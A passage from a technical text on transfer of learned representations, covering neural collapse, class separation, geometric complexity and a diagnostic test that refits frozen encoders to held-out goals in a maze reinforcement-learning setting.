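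In the extreme case, known as neural collapse, all images of a class map to the same point. No head can then learn a new task that requires distinctions within a class. Collapse can help, however, if the new task uses the old classes. When Kornblith and colleagues trained a new classifier for the original 1,000 classes on 40,000 images, the features with greater separation did substantially better. That also explains why the effect on pet breeds was mild, since 25 of the 37 breeds correspond directly to ImageNet classes.

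Kornblith and colleagues cite two groups that reached opposite conclusions about whether tightly clustered classes help a model learn new classes from a few examples. Goldblum and colleagues improved accuracy by increasing class separation, while Liu and colleagues improved it with a loss that reduced separation.

Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024), in *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, also found a benefit. Geometric complexity measures how sharply the features change when the input changes:

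geometric complexity = average over inputs of ‖∂φ(x)/∂x‖²

The norm sums the squares of all the partial derivatives. Training choices that lowered it also increased neural collapse, including on classes the network had never seen, and improved transfer to new tasks with few labelled examples.

Much of the disagreement may come from which classes collapse into tight clusters. A few labelled examples are enough to locate an unseen class if its images cluster tightly, but if only the training classes do, the features may have dropped whatever distinguishes the new ones. Kornblith and colleagues measured separation on the training classes, while the benefit Munn and colleagues found depends on the new classes. The distance between the tasks matters for the same reason. Similarly, ReLU encoders in the maze did well on goals near the source and badly on distant ones.

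Transfer also depends on which layer the features come from. The networks trained with different losses had similar features except in about the last third of their layers. Fine-tuning changes those late layers a lot, which helps explain why the car results in the table's last column are nearly identical. An experimenter whose features transfer badly could therefore end the encoder a layer or two earlier, though the head would then have to do more of the processing. RL agents may show a similar pattern across layers, since Halvagal and colleagues found that PPO grouped Pong states by action only in its last layers.

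Geometric complexity is easy to confuse with the complexity reduction score. Geometric complexity measures how steeply the features change over the input, while L_rep measures how steeply the value changes over the features. Multiplying every feature by ten makes geometric complexity a hundred times larger and L_rep ten times smaller, so the features count as less simple by the first measure and simpler by the second. A constant encoder gets a perfect result on both.

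### Finding the cause

The most useful check is to refit saved encoders to new targets. It adapts Lyle and colleagues' test to representation transfer:

1. Save the encoder early in source training, when the agent first solves the task, and at the end.
2. Choose new targets. In the maze, these can be the exact values for held-out goals, which need no reinforcement learning to compute.
3. Freeze each encoder, train the same kind of new head on it for the same number of steps, and record the error.
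4. Repeat with the encoder free to learn.

Random targets are easier to produce than held-out tasks, but they can give a good encoder a low score. In the repainted maze, an encoder that ignores colour would do badly at predicting a random function of the image, because that function depends on the colour. Held-out tasks avoid this problem by testing only the distinctions that could matter later.

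| Error with a frozen encoder | Error when the encoder can learn | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | The features are adequate, and the trouble lies in exploration, the step size or the data |
| High | Low | The encoder dropped distinctions, or arranged them so that the head can't use them, but can still learn |
| High | High | The network has lost capacity, for example through dead units |

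If the error is low for an encoder saved early in source training and high for one saved late, training went on too long, and the early encoder is the better one to reuse. If a frozen encoder has a high error at every stage of training, it may help to train on more varied source tasks or reuse an earlier layer.

The other signs suggest where to look:

| Sign | Possible harmless cause | Possible harmful cause | Check that decides |
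| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective rank falls | The encoder drops irrelevant detail, or training has only just begun | Dead units, or merged states that a later task needs apart | Count the units that are zero in every state, then compare the refitting error on held-out goals before and after the fall |
| Diversity falls | A few states with unusual features shrink all the other relative distances | The features keep little beyond the source values | Recompute the score without the outliers, then check whether pairs that are close in feature space need different values on held-out goals |
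| Complexity reduction rises | The features have been rearranged so that the head's job is easier | Larger features, nearly constant values, or a lookup table | Record the average feature distance, the range of the values and the rank: large distances suggest scale, a narrow range suggests flat values, and a rank close to the number of states suggests a lookup table |
| Learning stalls on a new task | The new task is hard for any agent | Missing distinctions, lost capacity, or features biased towards earlier tasks | Train an agent from scratch on the same task, then run the refitting test; if the refitting error is low and old tasks are still improving, look at the mix of training tasks before the size of the network |
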